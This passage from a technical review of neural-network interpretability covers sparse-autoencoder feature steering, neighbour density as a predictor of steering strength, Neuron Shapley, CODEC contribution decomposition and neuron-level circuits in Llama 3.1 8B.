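The study's remedy starts with the highest-ranked features and adds lower-ranked ones with similar output vectors, since an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features. Across 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, this raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and by 1.4 on average. The study supports the case against choosing features by activation alone, but it neither supports nor replaces the output score, because none of the rankings it tested measured a feature's effect on the output.

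*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares activation-based scores with measured steering effects more directly. Among the highest-scoring directions, the score and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. At 50%, the score is no better than chance for deciding whether to turn a feature up or down.

### Predicting how hard to push

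Even a feature that steers the model well needs a suitable steering strength, and finding it takes many runs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) tried to predict this strength from the SAE's weights. For each feature, they computed neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its output vector and the 50 most similar output vectors in the SAE. They then looked for the smallest steering coefficient, on a grid from 0.25 to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points.

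Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed a smaller push. Among the features that reached the threshold, the rank correlation between density and the required coefficient was:

| Model and layer | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
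| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The likely explanation is that steering one feature also steers its neighbours. If two output vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 times the first also moves the state by 5 in the direction of the second. In Gemma-2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

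Density predicts the order of the features but not their coefficients, and the study covers only refusal. When checked against an independent judge, the keyword test for refusals missed over 40% of them. In Gemma-2 2B, the relationship disappeared at layer 24, close to the output, where features tend to have the highest output scores.

Neighbour density supplements a test of output effects rather than replacing it. Before measuring steerability, Khan and colleagues discarded features that hardly changed the model's output distribution. They based this check on Arad and colleagues' work but summed the probability changes over the whole vocabulary, so the check doesn't depend on projected tokens. The correlations between neighbour density and steerability therefore apply to features that had already passed the check. They don't show that neighbour density could be used to find steerable features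 in an unfiltered SAE.

A feature that needs only a small push may also be less precise, because part of its effect comes from its neighbours. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict them from a feature's output vector, activation pattern and direct effect on the logits. It considers how consistent the steering effect is across contexts and how much other features change. Screening features in advance made steering cleaner on new contexts, but whether the effect became more consistent or other features changed less depended on the model, so a screening rule needs checking on each model before use.

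## When one neuron at a time is not enough

Ablation, clamping and steering often change one unit while the other units of its layer keep their values. This can hide what the unit does. Suppose two units feed a step whose output can't go above 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; z_1 + z_2)$$

When both activations are 1, $y$ is 1. Setting either one to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so $y$ doesn't change. Setting both to 0 removes the output. Trying more values of $z_1$ doesn't reveal unit 1's contribution, because as long as $z_2$ is 1, unit 1's output function is flat from zero upwards, so its slope is zero and clamping $z_1$ at 4 has no effect. Self-repair can give the same result, but it requires a later component to react to the removal, whereas here unit 2 was already supplying enough.

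### Redundancy, cooperation and shared credit

Two units interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The units above are redundant, so each looks useless when measured alone. Units can also cooperate. If $y$ is the product of their activations, for example, each unit measured alone seems to account for the whole output.

| Network, with both units at 1 | Drop when one unit is removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when both are removed | Shapley value of each unit |
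|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive: $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative: $z_1 \times z_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it shares out a result that several players produce together. To calculate it, remove both units, put them back one at a time, and record how much $y$ rises at each step. In the redundant network, whichever unit returns first raises $y$ from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each unit gets 0.5. For a set $N$ of units, where $V(S)$ is the network's score with only the units in $S$ intact, the value of unit $i$ is

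$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this formula to the parts of a neural network. The formula is the only way to divide the whole score among the units so that a unit that never changes the score gets nothing, interchangeable units get equal shares, and, when two scores are added together, each unit's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two scores.

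A fair share is only one number, and it doesn't show how the units interact. Each unit's share is 0.5 in all three networks in the table, but switching the output off requires removing both units in the redundant network and only one in the cooperative network. Ghorbani and Zou mention a more awkward case, in which two neurons help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Starting with both neurons removed, putting one back lowers the score by 1, and then putting the other back raises it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, each neuron's value is 0, the same as for a neuron that never does anything, although removing either one from the intact network would lower the score from 1 to 0.

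### What Neuron Shapley found, and what it cost

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. (Each filter produces one channel.) They removed filters by mean ablation and used accuracy on ImageNet photographs as the score. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

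Ghorbani and Zou also calculated the filters' Shapley values for four individual classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more than removing the filters that did the most damage when ablated alone. Redundancy would explain this, but so would the small sample. They used 25 images per class to choose the filters, so accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. Most single ablations probably changed no answers, which would leave most filters tied.

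Training can also change how much redundancy a network has. A smaller network trained with dropout had more filters with values close to zero, and it lost less performance when its most valuable filters were removed. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

The main drawback is the computation required. An exact calculation must cover every subset of units, and 20 units already have about a million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders for removing the filters. They stopped each run once accuracy had collapsed, usually after removing about 10% of the filters. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. The calculation still took 3,000 orders and 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Testing every pair of filters would require about 148 million joint ablations and would still miss redundancy among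 three or more.

A Shapley value also measures only how much a filter contributes to a score, without describing what the filter does. Ghorbani and Zou interpreted the important filters by looking at the images that activated them most, as in an input-based explanation. One of the critical filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms. The choice of score can make the values more specific. When the score was a gender classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of faces, the filters with the most negative values were the ones making the classifier less fair. Removing them raised its accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. But describing what a filter promotes would require a separate set of values for each possible output.

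### Grouping neurons by their contributions

Measuring units jointly takes far less work when we know which ones belong together. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for such groups with CODEC, a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on hidden neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations.

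For an image classifier, $y$ is usually the logit of the class that the network ranks highest. To calculate the contributions, CODEC moves the input in ten steps from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the full photograph. At each step it multiplies the slope of $y$ with respect to a neuron's activation by the change in that activation, and then it adds up the results. In the limit of very small steps, the contribution of neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$ is

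$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. This is a form of Integrated Gradients, a method that researchers more often use to attribute an output to pixels.

In the redundant network, suppose both activations rise together from 0 to 1. The slope of $y$ with respect to each activation is 1 until both activations reached 0.5, and zero after that. Each unit therefore contributes 0.5, and the contributions add up to $y$. Using only the slope at the end point would give both units zero. But the split depends on the path. If unit 1 reached 1 before unit 2 began to rise, unit 1 would contribute 1 and unit 2 would contribute 0.

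The formula is the same as for neuron conductance, an older measure that Ghorbani and Zou compared with Shapley values. To reduce Inception-v3 to guessing, they had to remove twice as many filters when they chose them by conductance as when they chose them by Shapley value. CODEC's advantage is speed. Calculating contributions for 16 layers of ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor.

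CODEC next adds up each channel's contributions over all positions in a photograph to get one number per channel for each photograph. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these numbers from a few "modes", weighted groups of channels that tend to contribute together. On ResNet-50, the autoencoder reproduced the numbers with an average $R^2$ of 0.85, about the same as the 0.84 for an autoencoder trained on activations. Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions to find the modes, so channels that mainly lower the top logit don't appear in them.

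### Removing and keeping CODEC's groups

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues chose the mode whose strength across photographs correlated best with a class, then removed its most heavily weighted channels. For black widow spiders, they used the two best modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only the spiders.

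Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, in that removing fewer channels stopped the network from predicting the class. The paper plots this comparison but gives no overall figure for the difference. The advantage isn't surprising, because a contribution to the top logit, unlike an activation, already depends on which class the network has chosen. Melander and colleagues also didn't compare the groups with a plain ranking of channels by their average contribution to a class, so the experiment is better evidence for using contributions than for grouping them.

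They also tested ViT-B, an image transformer, where the effects were weaker. Removing a whole feed-forward or attention layer reduced performance by only about 10%, since the residual stream still carried information from earlier layers. In the residual stream and the attention layers, activation-based groups correlated better with the classes than contribution-based groups, but contribution-based groups worked better for removing a class. In the second half of the network, removing residual-stream groups chosen by activation harmed other classes more than the intended one.

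The method has also been useful for models of the retina, where the same cell responded to different visual patterns depending on which modes were active together. Melander and colleagues tested only the method's running time on language models. Calculating contributions in Gemma-3n took about eight seconds for a 128-token input.

### Small circuits in a language model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look for groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that together produce a behaviour. They rank neurons by attribution, which is a neuron's activation, or the change in its activation between two sentences, multiplied by a modified slope of the output.

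The modified slope treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, the function's current ratio of output to input. It also holds attention weights fixed and halves the slope wherever two varying quantities are multiplied. In the earlier examples, $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ has an input of 2 and an output of 1, so it counts as multiplication by one half, and each unit gets 0.5. Each unit in the cooperative network also gets 0.5. The ordinary slope would have been 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. The method needs one backward pass, while the version of Integrated Gradients that the researchers used needs ten.

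The ranking was tested on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its mean. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is set to its mean. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

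Using both scores helps detect redundancy. In the redundant network, a circuit of unit 1 alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness score is also 1, because unit 2 still produces the whole output when unit 1 is gone. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. That is far more than one neuron, but a tiny part of a model with around 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Circuits built from SAE features needed about as many units.

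Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons with high attribution. From these they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capitals of other states.

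The exception was the "state" group. Its neurons may not matter much for the answer, or some of the 234 neurons outside the hand-picked set may do the same job. A joint test that leaves out one of the substitutes can miss redundancy, just as a single ablation does.

### The state-capital neuron

The neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23), can change the answer by itself. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same form as the Dallas one. On most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task on which replacing a single neuron's activation changed GPT-2 XL's answer. Their model was older, and they used natural activations from other prompts, so the two results are compatible.

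The neuron's automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals." This describes where in the text the neuron fires, but not what it does there. The description's makers chose it from 20 candidates based only on how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

The neuron's existing description could fit a neuron that promotes the names of capitals, since "is" comes just before the name in a sentence such as "The capital of Texas is". It would also fit a neuron that promotes "located" or one that only records the subject of the sentence. In the steering experiment, the prompt ended with "Answer:", not "is". If the neuron acts at that position, the two settings share what comes next. An output-based description would include this, but the existing one leaves it out.

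The addition neurons show the same problem. Across 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributed 1.70% of the combined value of the top five logits when the answer ended in 7, and 0.00% otherwise. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. Both years end in 7, but hardly anyone would infer from the description that the neuron helps with arithmetic.

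We still can't be sure whether the state-capital neuron raises the logits of capitals or lowers the logits of states. Suppose "Austin" has a logit of 3 and "Texas" a logit of 2. Without the neuron, "Austin" might fall to 1, or "Texas" might rise to 4, and either change would make "Texas" the top answer. The change in each logit would distinguish these cases, but the published plot shows the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city, and a rise in one answer's probability lowers the others.

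### Does the role belong to the neuron or the group?

One reading of this evidence is that some single neurons have a clear output role. The state-capital neuron and the addition neurons are good examples, but the researchers found them by searching for neurons with high attribution or a close link to one digit. These examples show that such neurons exist, but not that they are common. The state-capital result also covers only one form of question.

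On the other reading, many roles belong only to groups of neurons, and the addition neurons offer some support for this too. Neuron 3964 in layer 20 contributes most when the answer ends in 6 or 7, so other neurons must distinguish those answers. While developing ADAG, Arora and colleagues also observed that neurons responding to the same parts of a prompt often have opposite effects on the output. When they formed 16 groups with a standard clustering method, 14.4% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects. Requiring the neurons in a group to have both similar inputs and similar outputs reduced this to 0.1%. ADAG's output description of the "say a capital" group predicted the group's contributions with a correlation of 0.727, so words can describe a group's output role fairly well.

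Finding a circuit of 200 neurons doesn't show that the role belongs only to the group. If the neurons' effects add up, each neuron has a small role of its own. To find out, one can ablate each neuron separately, then ablate them all together, and compare the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. Suppose removing each of the four "say a capital" neurons alone lowers the lead of "Austin" over "Texas" by 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 logits, or 2 in total. If removing all four together also lowers the lead by 2 logits, their effects add up.

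| Drop when all four are removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 2 | The effects add up, so each neuron can have its own description |
| 4 | The neurons are partly redundant, and half of the effect is invisible in single ablations |
| 1 | The neurons depend on one another, so the single ablations count the same effect more than once |

The main and backup attention heads that Gong and colleagues removed together were partly redundant in this way. For the 23 neurons of the Dallas circuit, the comparison would take 24 ablated runs per question, and testing all the pairs would take another 253. The pairs are worth testing because redundancy in one pair can cancel cooperation in another, so the separate effects can add up to the combined effect even when they are not independent.

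For the state-capital neuron, the most useful test would be to repeat the steering with the other three neurons in its group removed. If the neuron still changed the same logits by about the same amount, including on questions worded differently, that would be strong evidence that it promotes state capitals on its own. If the effect disappeared, "promotes state capitals" would describe the group.
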